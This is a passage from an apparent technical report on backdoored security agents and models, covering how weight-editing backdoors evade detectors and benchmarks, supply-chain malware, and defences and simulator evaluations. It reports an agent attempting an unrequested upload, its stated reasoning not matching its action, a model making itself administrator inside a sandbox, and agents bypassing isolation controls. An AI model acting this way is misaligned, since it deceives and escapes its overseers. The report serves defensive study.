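Vyas tested BIRD and SHINE against his weight-editing and memory attacks and reports that both attacks evaded the defences. One possible reason is that BIRD relies on the high rewards an agent learns to expect during poisoned training. Editing the weights can change the agent's actions directly, without teaching it to expect a reward.

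### False alarms and blocked actions on a live network

When an alarm goes off in a game, the safeguard can substitute another move. On a network, the fallback that looks safest is to block the agent's action and do nothing, which is what the attacker wants if the backdoor makes the agent stop acting. An alarm therefore has to bring in a person or a second defender that can act and is available whenever the agent is running.

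The reward formula for the factory network gives a rough idea of how serious a safeguard's mistakes are. If the safeguard causes a needless Restore, blue loses 1 point. If it wrongly blocks a Restore while red controls the operational server, red can use Impact again, and blue loses 11 points in that step. Operators of a real factory may weigh these mistakes differently, since restoring the operational server could halt production.

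False alarms would also be frequent compared with real ones. BehaviorGuard's whole-run alarm is set to go off in about 5% of clean runs, so an owner who checked the agent once an hour could expect about eight false alarms a week. At Neural Watchdog's published rates, if one episode in 10,000 contained a trigger, only about one alarm in 327 would be correct. An analyst who had to investigate every alarm would soon stop taking them seriously.

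The false alarms may also come during a real attack, when they would do the most harm. Both detectors learn what is normal from clean runs, and a defender fighting a new kind of intrusion will probably show unusual activity and choose unusual actions. The safeguard could then override the agent even though it has no backdoor. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that BehaviorGuard may need a new baseline when opponents change, and opponents on a network change constantly.

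These are only estimates, because the published tests didn't use network defence agents. Vyas says he didn't try Neural Watchdog on network defence because the field had no established backdoor benchmarks. Yu and colleagues used games and simulated robots. The simulated radio network in *Plan2Cleanse* comes closest to a working network, but its agent manages connections and doesn't defend against intruders.

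The owner could first try the safeguard on a live network without putting the network at risk, by having it record the actions it would have blocked instead of blocking them. Analysts could then judge a sample of those actions. A few weeks of records would show the rate of false alarms and how often the safeguard would have stopped a necessary action. To measure how many triggered actions the safeguard catches, the owner would still need to run an agent with a known backdoor on an isolated copy of the network.

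## Incidents in the wild and measures of prevention

There is little evidence of backdoors in use outside laboratories. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the Lazarus weight-editing attack when it published the technique in November 2026. The incidents below involve malicious code in a model file, a dispute over monitoring code, and an upload attempt that nobody has fully explained. None is a confirmed case of a backdoored security agent or security model.

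This is only weak evidence that such backdoors are rare. A working backdoor shows few signs until someone uses its trigger, and a wrongly closed alert looks like an ordinary mistake. Microsoft's statement also covers only one technique, which had just become public.

### Malicious code in model files

Attackers hide ordinary malware in files that look like models. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository found in March 2026 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The repository contained no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte file in Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads it. Loading this file gave the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The file had 108 downloads in three days, though some may have come from automated tools. Hugging Face's scanners had either found nothing or not finished scanning.

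Such an attack needs no trigger and no trained behaviour, and an analyst can read the malicious instructions in the file. An organisation can block it by accepting only formats that store numbers and no code, such as safetensors. A model edited with Lazarus would still get through, because Lazarus changes only numbers.

In 2023, researchers at Mithril Security also uploaded an altered model to Hugging Face, a public site, in a demonstration cited by Zeng and colleagues. They had edited GPT-J-6B to repeat a chosen falsehood, and the edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. This was a demonstration rather than an attack, but it showed that an attacker could distribute such a model.

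The word "backdoor" also appears in disputes about ordinary software. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* reports that a Chinese government database warned that versions of Claude Code released between April and June 2026 could send users' location and identity to remote servers without consent. Anthropic says the code was there to detect prohibited access and attempts to copy its models. The disputed code is part of the program around the model, not behaviour the model learned, so specialists can inspect it directly.

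### The Qwen upload attempt

One incident in October 2026 looked like hidden behaviour in a model's weights. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, gave a first-hand account in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October. It had been testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' tasks. The model had to write a rule for detecting malware that someone downloads to a temporary folder with the program curl and then runs.

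Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that the agent listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read the network settings. It then issued a command to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no connection to the outside.

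Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a fresh run of the same task produced a correct rule. Even at that rate, there could be up to 100 such calls a week in a service handling 10 million agent steps a week.

To look for a cause, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model wrote the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

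These increases are partly to be expected, because a command that saves a download needs a web address, and a sound model would also have written one. If every watchlisted host was part of a web address, such hosts appeared in about one address in eight before the change and one in four after it. On that assumption, the model's choice of hosts accounts for only a doubling, and the rest of the 46-fold rise came from the model writing more addresses.

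Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, offers an innocent explanation. If some of Alibaba's training tasks involved saving files to its own cloud storage, the model may have learned to do this from them. Cornelißen also collects objections to Cohere's evidence. Cohere published only one record of the original attempt, and nobody had run other models in the same environment. VentureBeat later found nothing at the storage address, although the address may have existed during the test.

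Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) notes that Cohere sells its own models to governments and could gain business if they distrust Chinese ones. It also describes a sceptic who examined the published records and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

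### What the replays showed

Three days later, Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) reported 64 replays of the incident. Check Point also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security products, including some for AI agents. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, explains that each replay began partway through the recorded command, after the test string, and let the model fill in the destination.

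The model produced 52 different hosts, some of them invalid or apparently local. No single host can therefore have appeared more than 13 times, or in about 20% of the replays. By comparison, one model edited with Lazarus produced its planted command in at least 98.8% of triggered sessions. The replays are evidence against a backdoor that sends data to one fixed address, but they don't rule out one that only starts an upload. Some of the 52 hosts could also be different storage names at the same provider.

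In a second experiment, Check Point started from an earlier point and swapped the order of two transfer programs, curl and wget, in the agent's check of which programs were installed. This changed how often the model then wrote a network command with curl. Such sensitivity is consistent with a confused agent continuing a pattern in the text, but a backdoor's trigger can also depend on exact wording.

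As Wes points out, both experiments began after the model had started a tool call, so they can't show how often it would start an unrequested upload. Measuring that requires fresh runs. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 calls, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Cohere's single clean re-run is also inconclusive. It makes it less likely that there is a backdoor which the task alone reliably activates. But the trigger could have been something the model wrote during the first run, such as the earlier conversation that, according to Cornelißen, the model had invented.

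Better evidence would come from changing one part of the task at a time in many fresh runs. If a particular phrase or date raised the upload rate from almost nothing to a level an attacker could use, a backdoor would become much more plausible. A general habit would instead appear across many file-transfer tasks. Running other models in the same environment would show whether the environment encourages the behaviour.

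The destination also matters, because an attacker would want valuable data to reach an address they control. This upload contained a test string, and the address may not have existed. The behaviour could still be harmful, because an outsider who learned of it might be able to register one of the names the model invents.

Even a reproducible trigger wouldn't prove that someone had planted it, because an accident and an attack could leave the same behaviour in the weights, as with Alice's alerts. Alibaba holds the training records that might show which happened, but it had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October.

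An owner can limit the agent before getting that answer. Wes recommends withholding broad authority from this model while the investigation continues. Training can also produce harmful behaviour without any backdoor. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage such behaviour in its own models, but acknowledges that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviour before release is still difficult.

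### Vetting the training data

In the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues, who include staff of the US standards institute NIST, advise organisations to combine several safeguards because no single one is sufficient. They recommend sourcing data carefully, checking where models come from, using filters and monitoring while a model runs, and having a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use.

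Vetting the training data stops outsiders from planting backdoors through files, web pages or log entries they contribute. But Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to check all the public data and models it relies on. The best place to start is the data the organisation adds itself, such as past investigations used to fine-tune a triage model, because there is much less of it.

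Spot checks can miss poisoned examples. Suppose a reviewer inspects 500 randomly chosen examples out of 10,000. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, the sample will almost certainly include at least one. If 0.1% are poisoned, which was enough for some of the attacks on malware and traffic classifiers, the reviewer has about a 60% chance of seeing none. The reviewer also has to recognise a poisoned example, which is harder in a clean-label attack because the label is correct.

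Counting training examples by source can help detect an attacker who needs to add many of them. A count by user would have revealed Alice's mislabelled alerts in Karlsen and Eilertsen's training data. An attacker who spread the examples over many accounts would be harder to spot. The tests on malware data showed a similar weakness in filters for unusual values.

### Securing the training system and its components

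Isolating the training system makes it harder for an outsider to rewrite recorded games or replace a checkpoint. Q-Incept, the attack that taught the factory network's defender to sleep, depends on that kind of access. The case for isolation is based on what such attacks require, not on an experiment comparing isolated systems with open ones.

Isolation can also fail. Zeng and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an internal security test with some safeguards disabled, bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. An organisation should therefore test its barriers. Barriers do little against an employee with legitimate access, so no one person should be able to change both the training records and the logs used to check them.

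An isolated system can still run a doctored simulator or library that its owner installed. Pinning every component to a set version prevents unnoticed updates, and reviewing the components' code could expose a malicious rollout buffer. Checking that rewards fall within their possible range also catches some attacks, but not Daze, which does not change the rewards.

A team could look for an attack like Daze by playing the same moves from the same starting conditions in the simulator and in a trusted version, then comparing the resulting states. Comparing two copies from the same publisher might not reveal a backdoor, because both could contain it. For the factory network, the team could use the repaired CybORG++ simulator as the second version, but its bug fixes would also cause differences, and someone would have to examine each one.

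### Signing the weights

A digital signature lets a buyer check that a file is exactly the one its developer released. This protects against an attacker who replaces a checkpoint in storage or offers an altered copy for download. The fake Qwen2 file would have failed this check if users had required a signature from Qwen's developers. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would presumably have passed, because nobody has suggested that Cohere tested an altered copy.

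A signature protects a model better than a checksum posted on the same site, because an intruder who controls the site can replace both the model and the checksum. But the buyer must get the developer's public key from somewhere else, and the developer must keep the private key safe. Signatures also don't protect against an insider who can sign releases, since that person could sign a poisoned model.

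Many people download a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version of a model instead of the original release, and any such change invalidates the original signature. Bot Mutiny cites a count of more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen. For signatures to cover these versions, each developer in the chain would have to sign their own version and name the model they started from. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and after each update.

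Signing doesn't detect a backdoor that was already in the file when the developer signed it. A check at loading time doesn't protect against attacks such as InfRLhammer, which change the model in memory after it has loaded. Zeng and colleagues also warn that a model's popularity isn't evidence that it is safe. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had over three million downloads when Cohere published its account.

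### Limiting what the agent can do

Narrow permissions limit the damage from any harmful action, whatever its cause, though they don't keep a backdoor out of a model. In the Qwen incident, the blocked connection stopped the upload without anyone having to know why the model attempted it. Cohere could rely on a sandbox with no outside connection, but a security agent that looks up threats or isolates machines needs some access. Its owner therefore has to decide which destinations and commands to allow.

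Cornelißen recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those a task needs, and separately blocking the internal address that supplies cloud access keys. The list of permitted destinations should be specific, because permitting a cloud provider's entire storage service, for example, would let an agent upload files to an attacker's account there. The owner should also log blocked attempts, since they may be the only sign that an agent has misbehaved.

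A sandbox also needs limits on what happens inside it. In another of Cohere's tests, the model tried to create a disk in memory, which requires administrator rights. When the container blocked the attempt, the model used a Linux feature to make itself the administrator of a private environment, as Constantin reports. Cornelißen advises switching that feature off.

Restricting an agent's permissions can't prevent harm caused by its inaction. The poisoned defender on the factory network caused harm just by staying idle, and a triage model can do so just by closing an alert. Removing a defender's permission to restore machines would make an attack easier, unless someone else can restore them in time.

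### Asking a person

Human approval can stop a conspicuous action even when the agent has permission to take it. An analyst who asked for a detection rule, for example, would have good reason to reject a command that uploads a file to Beijing. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends approval for high-impact steps such as running commands or changing permissions.

An analyst who approves an agent's actions needs to see the exact command and the original evidence. Qwen's written reasoning did not match its next action, and Pandey and Bhujang found that text planted in logs can distort a model's summaries. An analyst who relied on such reasoning or summaries could be misled along with the agent. If approval requests are frequent, people may also start approving them without reading them.

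Waiting for approval is a problem on a network where one missed move can give an intruder full control of a server. An owner could let the agent isolate an ordinary workstation at once and require approval only for steps that would stop production. That choice should depend on the harm a delay could cause as well as the harm from a wrong action.

An agent sends no approval request when it fails to act. For triage, an organisation can require a person to confirm that serious alerts are harmless, and recheck a random sample of the rest. If analysts recheck 10% of closed alerts, they have a 10% chance of seeing an attack that produced one alert, and about a 65% chance of seeing at least one alert from an attack that produced ten. Rechecking is therefore more likely to expose a backdoor that an intruder uses repeatedly than to stop its first use.

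### A second detector

A second detector can catch attacks that the first one misses, but only if it doesn't miss the same ones. Using a different model doesn't guarantee this. Karlsen and Eilertsen's Llama and Qwen models, trained on the same mislabelled data, both dismissed all of Alice's malicious alerts, so neither would have caught the attacks the other missed.

The second detector should therefore have a different base model, different training data and preferably a different supplier. Another option is a written rule, such as one that raises an alarm whenever someone gains administrator rights on a critical server. Poisoned training data can't change such a rule. An intruder may still get around it, but would have to defeat two defences that work differently.

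It also needs its own source of event data. If it receives only the alerts that the first model passed on, it can't recover the ones the first model closed. If both depend on the same log collector, someone who controls the collector can hide an attack from both.

When the two detectors disagree, letting either one raise an alert catches more attacks but also gives analysts more false alarms to investigate. Requiring both to agree would reduce that work, but a backdoor in either one could then suppress an alert. For a critical server, letting either detector raise an alert is safer, provided the second is accurate enough that analysts keep investigating its alerts.

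## How network defence agents perform in simulation

Even without a backdoor, a defence agent is worth deploying only if it protects the network well. Most of the evidence on how well agents do this comes from simulators, because nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a working network. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no defender in production use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

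### Scores in the second challenge

The organisers of CAGE Challenge 2 ran each agent for 1,000 games in each of nine settings, which combined the three scripted attackers with the three game lengths. They averaged the total reward in each setting and added up the nine averages, so a perfect score is zero. Wolk and colleagues, who came second, list these totals:

| Defender | Total score |
|---|---|
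| CardiffUni (first place) | −54.57 |
| Multi-Ensemble (second place) | −57.14 |
| Basic PPO agent supplied by the organisers | −95.47 |
| Rule that only uses Restore | −823.89 |
| Random moves | −2,015.61 |
| Always sleeps | −3,112.20 |

The restore-only rule lost about 658 points against the two active attackers, so it must have lost the other 165 against the attacker that does nothing. The games against that attacker total 180 steps, and only Restore loses points in them, so the rule was restoring a machine on about nine steps out of ten. Kiely and colleagues report that almost all the learned agents lost nothing against this attacker.

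Differences among the top agents are much smaller. The third-placed agent scored −57.05, slightly better than Wolk and colleagues' second-placed agent did in their own run, so chance could have decided the order. Wolk and colleagues also trained a defender that received no false alarms, missed no attacks and knew which attacker it faced. It scored −54.73, about the same as the winner. This suggests that the challenge can no longer separate good agents very well, although they barely tuned that defender, so its score is not an upper limit.

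### What the winning agents learned

Hierarchical agents did best overall in Kiely and colleagues' comparison. These agents typically contain one policy for each attacker and a selector that identifies the attacker. The Multi-Ensemble instead takes a vote among 37 models. The winning agent also relied on human knowledge of the network. According to *Strategic Cyber Defense via Reinforcement Learning-Guided Combinatorial Auctions* (2025), the agent's developers added decoy choices suited to each machine and a memory of which machines the attacker had scanned.

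Several of the best agents rely mainly on decoys, which take blue one step to place and usually use up at least two of red's. The winner appeared to use a different strategy, analysing machines and removing red before it could gain root access. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* by recording the true state of every machine during the games. Remove made up about 56% of the winner's moves. But Remove only works where red has user-level access, and just 0.26% of the winner's moves were Removes used in that situation, so only about one Remove in 200 could have had any effect.

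Restore and decoys accounted for most of the effective defence. When red broke into an enterprise server, the winner and the third-placed agent restored it immediately, and they generally cleared intrusions within a step or two. About two-thirds of their Restores were unnecessary, because Remove would have worked without a penalty. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given red root access directly.

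The score doesn't penalise a pointless Remove, so the winner could use it whenever there was nothing else to do. This habit would help an attacker hide a backdoor. Both agents chose Sleep only when the attacker was inactive, so a Sleep during an attack would stand out in their logs. A Remove on the wrong machine would do as little to stop the intruder as a Sleep, but it would look like the winner's normal behaviour.

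### Scores in the fourth challenge

CAGE Challenge 4 has five blue agents that defend a larger network together. The number of machines varies from game to game, actions take several steps, and red can test whether a service is a decoy. Blue loses points when office users can't work or reach a service, and when red completes an Impact action. The score is the average point total over 500-step games.

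Researchers mostly compare new agents with KEEP, which represents the network as a graph, and H-MARL Expert, which divides the defence into subtasks and uses expert rules to choose between them. KEEP's published score is −193.68 and H-MARL Expert's is −129.53. Rice and colleagues reran the released agents and obtained −191.34 and −131.34, respectively. A simpler design outscored KEEP in *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026). Its five PPO agents, which each learned only from their own observations, scored −171.09 as a team, compared with −202.34 for KEEP in the same tests.

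### Language models as defenders

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4o-mini in all five blue positions. Across several scripted attackers, this team averaged −2,547, while a team of KEEP agents averaged −493. The language models also took about 104 times as long to run. Against an attacker that concentrated on Impact, the GPT-4o-mini team scored worse than a team that did nothing.

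The comparison used only two games per setting and a model that is weak by current standards, so the gap may be much smaller now. The prompt also put the language models at a disadvantage. It left out the scoring and included a warning that Restore disrupts service, which may explain why they avoided Restore.

Unlike KEEP, a language model can state a reason for each move. Castro and colleagues collected 499 such reasons from one game, in which the stronger o3-mini model played alongside four KEEP agents. They sorted them into four groups: routine checks and decoys during quiet periods, responses to alerts, attempts to find out why a decoy had failed, and checks that a decoy was working. An analyst could follow this reasoning, but the model sometimes changed the meaning of an action or misread which agent had sent a warning. A stated reason may also have little to do with what produced the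 move, as when Qwen's reasoning didn't match its upload attempt.

An RL agent's recorded actions can also be misleading. Castro and colleagues describe KEEP as passive because it often chose Monitor and Sleep. Rice and colleagues explain many of these moves differently. KEEP gives no new order while an agent is still carrying out the last one, and its software turns the missing order into Monitor. The simulator also records Sleep for busy agents. A Sleep caused by a backdoor would therefore be harder to spot in CAGE 4 logs than in CAGE 2 logs.

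### Faults in the simulators

A score is also only as reliable as the simulator that produces it. *CybORG++* lists three kinds of fault in the original CAGE 2 software:

- Some actions did not work as intended. The simulator mistook one type of decoy for another, nothing could remove the "Femitter" decoy from a machine, and some exploits failed on machines where they should have worked.
- Rewards for exploits were inconsistent, as mentioned earlier.
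- Observations sometimes omitted successful break-ins, which made attacks on certain machines much harder to detect.

Training can adapt an agent to such faults. Kiely and colleagues found that the winner favoured the Femitter decoy and that the second-placed agent used it heavily against B-line. A decoy that nobody can remove is unusually valuable, so the fault may have raised both scores. *CybORG++* does not rescore the competition agents on the repaired software, so the size of any effect is unknown. The missing observations also complicate testing for backdoors, because a defender may ignore a break-in that the simulator never reported.

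*CybORG++* also includes MiniCAGE, a simplified version that runs up to 1,000 times as fast when it plays many games at once, which makes much broader testing practical. Its developers compared it with the original using six pairings of simple scripted agents, and the scores matched closely. They did not check whether learned agents, which are more likely to depend on small details, behave the same way in both.

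In CAGE 4, if a blue agent receives an order while it is busy, the simulator discards the order without an error message. It still deducts 1 point if the discarded order was a Restore, a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables omit. KEEP and H-MARL avoid wasted orders by checking whether each agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its average loss grew by 146 points, more than doubling, even though every action carried out on the network stayed the same.

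The penalty for using Restore also affects the ranking. In Rice and colleagues' paired tests, KEEP lost 51 more points than H-MARL, and the penalty accounted for 40 of them. Most of the gap therefore reflects how often the two defenders used Restore, rather than harm to their users.

Chance makes small differences in score hard to interpret. The official test fixes the random events on the network but not the policy's random choices. For KEEP, an average over 100 games has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the top two entries on the leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. Scores also vary between training runs, ranging from −317 to −190 when Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times with a corrected version of its training program. Such variation could hide tampering, as could the noise in the CAGE 2 poisoning experiment.

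### Changed networks and unfamiliar attackers

Wolk and colleagues tested their CAGE 2 agents on three altered networks without retraining them. In the first, they swapped the identities of four user machines, including their operating systems, which also changed red's route. In the second, they swapped two enterprise servers. In the third, they gave red extra routes from the user machines to the servers.

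| Agent | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| One policy, trained on a series of settings | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| One policy, trained on a mix of attackers | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |

The best agent on the original network was the worst of these three after either swap. Because each machine has its own fixed bits in the observation, an agent can learn facts about that machine which no longer hold after a swap. Decoys also depend on the operating system, so a learned choice of decoy may not work on the new one. The restore-only rule uses no such facts and scored within a few per cent of its original result, but it still did far worse than any of the learned agents. Wolk and colleagues consider the extra routes the most realistic change, because an owner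 usually knows what each machine runs but may not know every route between machines.

They also changed Meander so that it could break into the same machine more than once. This made it less efficient, and a defender that always slept lost 18% fewer points. But the Multi-Ensemble lost 38% more, and its average score over 100 steps fell from −19.45 to −26.83. The drop is small in points, but it shows that a weaker attacker can be harder to stop if its behaviour is new to the defender.

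Changing the input format can reduce a defender's dependence on particular machines. Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues trained a defender that receives the network as a graph and applies the same calculation to every machine (*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, 2025). On networks with user machines added or removed, its median score was similar to that of agents trained for each network, although its results varied more on the networks that differed most from the original. All the networks kept the same division into three subnets, and the tests used only the Meander attacker and games of 30 steps.

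### Attackers that adapt to the defender

All these attackers follow a script, whereas a real intruder can look for the defender's weaknesses. Masukawa and colleagues automated that search with Trident, a system built from language models. One model summarises the logs of earlier games, a second plans a new attack strategy, and a third turns the plan into a program that plays as red. The planner, which has 7 billion parameters, receives a reward that depends on how much damage the program does. Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each defender and kept the defender fixed.

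The table gives the defenders' average scores in CAGE 4 against the standard attacker and three alternatives.

| Defender | Standard attacker | Untrained planner | Attacker trained with PPO | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −202 | −499 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −598 | −272 | −850 |
| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −1,701 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Separate PPO agents | −171 | −436 | −262 | −1,717 |

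Trident increased the defenders' losses by an average of 628%. In CyberWheel, another simulator, it reduced the defender's score from 4,575 to 36. The PPO attacker reduced it slightly further, to −66, so Trident is not always the strongest test. But training an attacker doesn't guarantee a strong one. Against the other version of H-MARL, the PPO attacker did much less damage than the standard script.

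Some of the successful strategies were simple. In one published example from CAGE 4, the planner set red to favour machines it already controlled over those it had only discovered. Rice and colleagues set similar priorities by hand, using Trident's format, and made red move faster towards root access and Impact. Their attacker lowered H-MARL Expert's score to −843, almost exactly as Trident did, and KEEP's to −1,116. An attacker can therefore exploit weaknesses in these defenders without a trained language model.

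*The Art of Digital Deception*, a master's thesis (Meijer, 2024), describes how an attacker can evade a CAGE 2 defender that has no backdoor. Meijer trained the defender against the usual scripted attackers, then used PPO to train a new attacker against it. The new attacker couldn't read the defender's weights or alter its observations, and influenced it only through ordinary moves on the network. The defender had prevented Impact in 100% of games against Meander and 99.7% against B-line. Against the new attacker, it did so in 59.4% of 100-step games and 49.4% of 150-step games. The new attacker gained root access to the operational server in 99.7% of the 100-step games.

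The adaptation mattered, because an earlier version of the attacker, trained against a passive defender, never got beyond the first subnet. The adapted attacker learned to get past decoys and to distract the defender. While it controlled an enterprise server, it would escalate its privileges again on a user machine. The defender tended to respond to the user machine and leave the server alone. This sequence works much like an in-distribution trigger, although nobody planted it.

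In both studies, the attacker practised extensively. Meijer's attacker trained against the fixed defender for 2 million steps, equivalent to 20,000 games of 100 steps. An intruder couldn't practise that much on a live network without being noticed, but could do so privately with a copy of the defender. A planted trigger needs none of this practice, which is one reason an attacker might still prefer a backdoor.

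### How a hidden trigger passes the test

The CAGE 2 evaluation runs each defender for 360,000 steps against active attackers, but only two scripts control those attackers. A trigger that requires moves neither script makes will never appear, however many games the organisers run. One script, Meander, doesn't return to a machine it has successfully exploited, even after the defender has cleaned it. The other, B-line, rarely breaks into user machines. A trigger consisting of a second break-in on a cleaned user machine would therefore seldom, if ever, occur in the test, although an intruder could easily produce it.

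Even if the trigger does appear during testing, its effect on the average score can be too small to notice. Against B-line over 100 steps, the winner's average has a 95% confidence interval from −14.01 to −13.51. If a trigger appeared in two of the 1,000 games and lowered the score by 100 points each time, the average would fall by only 0.2 points, which is within that margin of error. The two games would stand out in a list of the worst results, so evaluators should publish and examine the worst results as well as the average.

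Adaptive attackers produce a wider range of situations, but they may still miss a planted trigger. Training rewards them for any successful attack, so they may settle on an ordinary weakness long before they try a rare combination of moves. None of these studies tested an adaptive attacker against a defender with a known backdoor. Such a test would need several clean defenders for comparison, all trained in the same way, because an adaptive attacker can also defeat an agent without a backdoor, as Meijer's did.

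## Tests on emulated networks and cyber ranges

A simulator computes the result of each move from a few rules. An emulated network consists of virtual machines running real operating systems and services, so log entries can arrive late and commands can fail. A cyber range is a controlled facility where people run real attack and defence tools against such a network. Agents often perform worse there than in the simulator where they trained, a drop called the sim-to-real gap. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites an early result for CybORG, the software behind the CAGE challenges, in which policies trained in its simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulator.

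### Two parts of the gap

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, drew on a workshop of 25 specialists and divide the gap into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the training network and the real one, including its machines, users and attackers. Training on a production network with real users and attackers would remove it. The *modelling gap* arises when developers turn network defence into a reinforcement-learning task, and it has four sources:

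- Observations: a simulator may tell the agent things that no monitoring tool could know, such as whether an intruder controls a machine.
- Actions: each choice in the simulator needs a matching command that works on a real machine.
- Timing: in many simulators the attacker and defender take turns and every move lasts one step. On a real network, a scan or a repair can take minutes, and the attacker doesn't wait.
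- Rewards: a single number has to represent both security and uninterrupted work.

The length of a step also changes how much real time the discount factor covers. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Those 100 steps take 50 minutes if each lasts 30 seconds, but about eight minutes if each lasts five seconds. An agent trained with one step length and run with another will plan over the wrong period.

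More realistic virtual machines reduce only the virtualisation gap. An agent trained on a perfect copy of a network could still fail if its observations left out the logs it needed.

### From a log entry to a command

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, connected a learned defender to a network called ADS-24. The network runs in Crate, the cyber range of the Swedish Defence Research Agency. If an intruder tries to exploit a weakness in the file server, the response goes through five steps:

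1. The monitoring program Wazuh matches an entry in the server's log to one of its rules and sends an alert to a central database.
2. The defence software asks for new alerts every 30 seconds. It uses a handwritten table to translate this one into an attack step that the agent knows, "attempt to use a vulnerability", and attaches it to the file server.
3. The software adds the attack step to a description of the network's machines, connections and past events. The agent reads the whole description and chooses one action. It can wait, switch off a machine, or block traffic between a machine and the other subnets.
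4. If the agent decides to isolate the server, the software sends the request to Wazuh, which adds a blocking rule to the firewall.
5. The software records the server as isolated as soon as it has sent the request.

An alert that just misses one query waits 30 seconds for the next. The agent also chooses only one action at a time, so it would need about five minutes to isolate ten machines. Wazuh sometimes failed to carry out a command because its queue was full, but the agent's records still showed the action as complete. A shutdown is hard to confirm because a machine that is off can't reply.

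Actions also had side effects. The first version of the isolation command cut a machine off from every other subnet, including the one that collected alerts, so the agent could no longer see what the intruder was doing on the isolated machine.

The translation table also caused errors. Nyberg and colleagues built it from a week of recorded alerts and linked most of them to an attack step, even if ordinary activity had caused them. With no attacker on the network, there was still a false alert for each attack step in 1.7% of time steps, or 3.3% when simulated users were active. At the higher rate, an agent would receive about eight false alerts for each attack step in two hours. Because of a fault, one kind of attack step, an attempt to reach other subnets, never matched any event, so the agents could not detect it.

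Earlier tests on emulated networks used fewer than ten machines and assumed that the network would stay the same. One newer agent sees each machine's type and connections but not its name, so it doesn't need retraining when someone adds or removes a machine. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, address the same problem with an agent whose neural network doesn't depend on the computer network's layout. They used copies of one trained agent to defend network segments of different shapes and sizes.

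### Two hours on a Swedish cyber range

The 37 machines in ADS-24 handle maintenance, spare parts and salaries, and most of them run Windows. Simulated staff exchange emails, open files and use internal websites. A simulated administrator occasionally runs commands on other machines, which can look like an intrusion.

The attacker is Lore, an automated tool that starts from a log server. It takes the fastest route to the payroll server in its "Guided" setting, but chooses targets more randomly and can use more kinds of attack in its "Exploratory" setting. Each test lasted two hours, about as long as Lore needed to reach its goals on an undefended network.

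The scoring rates each machine from 1 to 5 on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The penalty for a compromised machine is the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings at every step. The penalty for switching a machine off is its availability rating, and the penalty for isolating it is half that. For the file server, a break-in loses 2 + 2 = 4 points per step and a shutdown also loses 4, so shutting it down because of a false alarm carries the same penalty as losing it to the attacker.

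Nyberg and colleagues trained two versions of a reinforcement-learning agent called Vejde on 2 million simulated steps, varying the attacker, its starting point and the network. One version received perfect alerts, while the other received noisy alerts with 1% false positives and 1% false negatives for each attack step. The same training on one copy of the range, where each step takes 30 seconds, would have taken nearly two years.

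They compared these agents with a simple rule that responds to every reported attack step with the matching defence, and with a defender that does nothing. Five people with log analysis experience also did the task, using Wazuh's dashboard and a web form that offered the same two defensive actions. The table shows average scores, and zero is a perfect score.

| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, with users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, with users |
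|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,904 | −2,883 | −11,020 | −10,875 |
| Simple rule | −4,721 | −9,525 | −11,586 | −12,157 |
| Vejde, perfect alerts in training | −6,307 | −13,205 | −12,422 | −14,270 |
| Vejde, noise in training | −3,214 | −5,812 | −7,779 | −8,597 |
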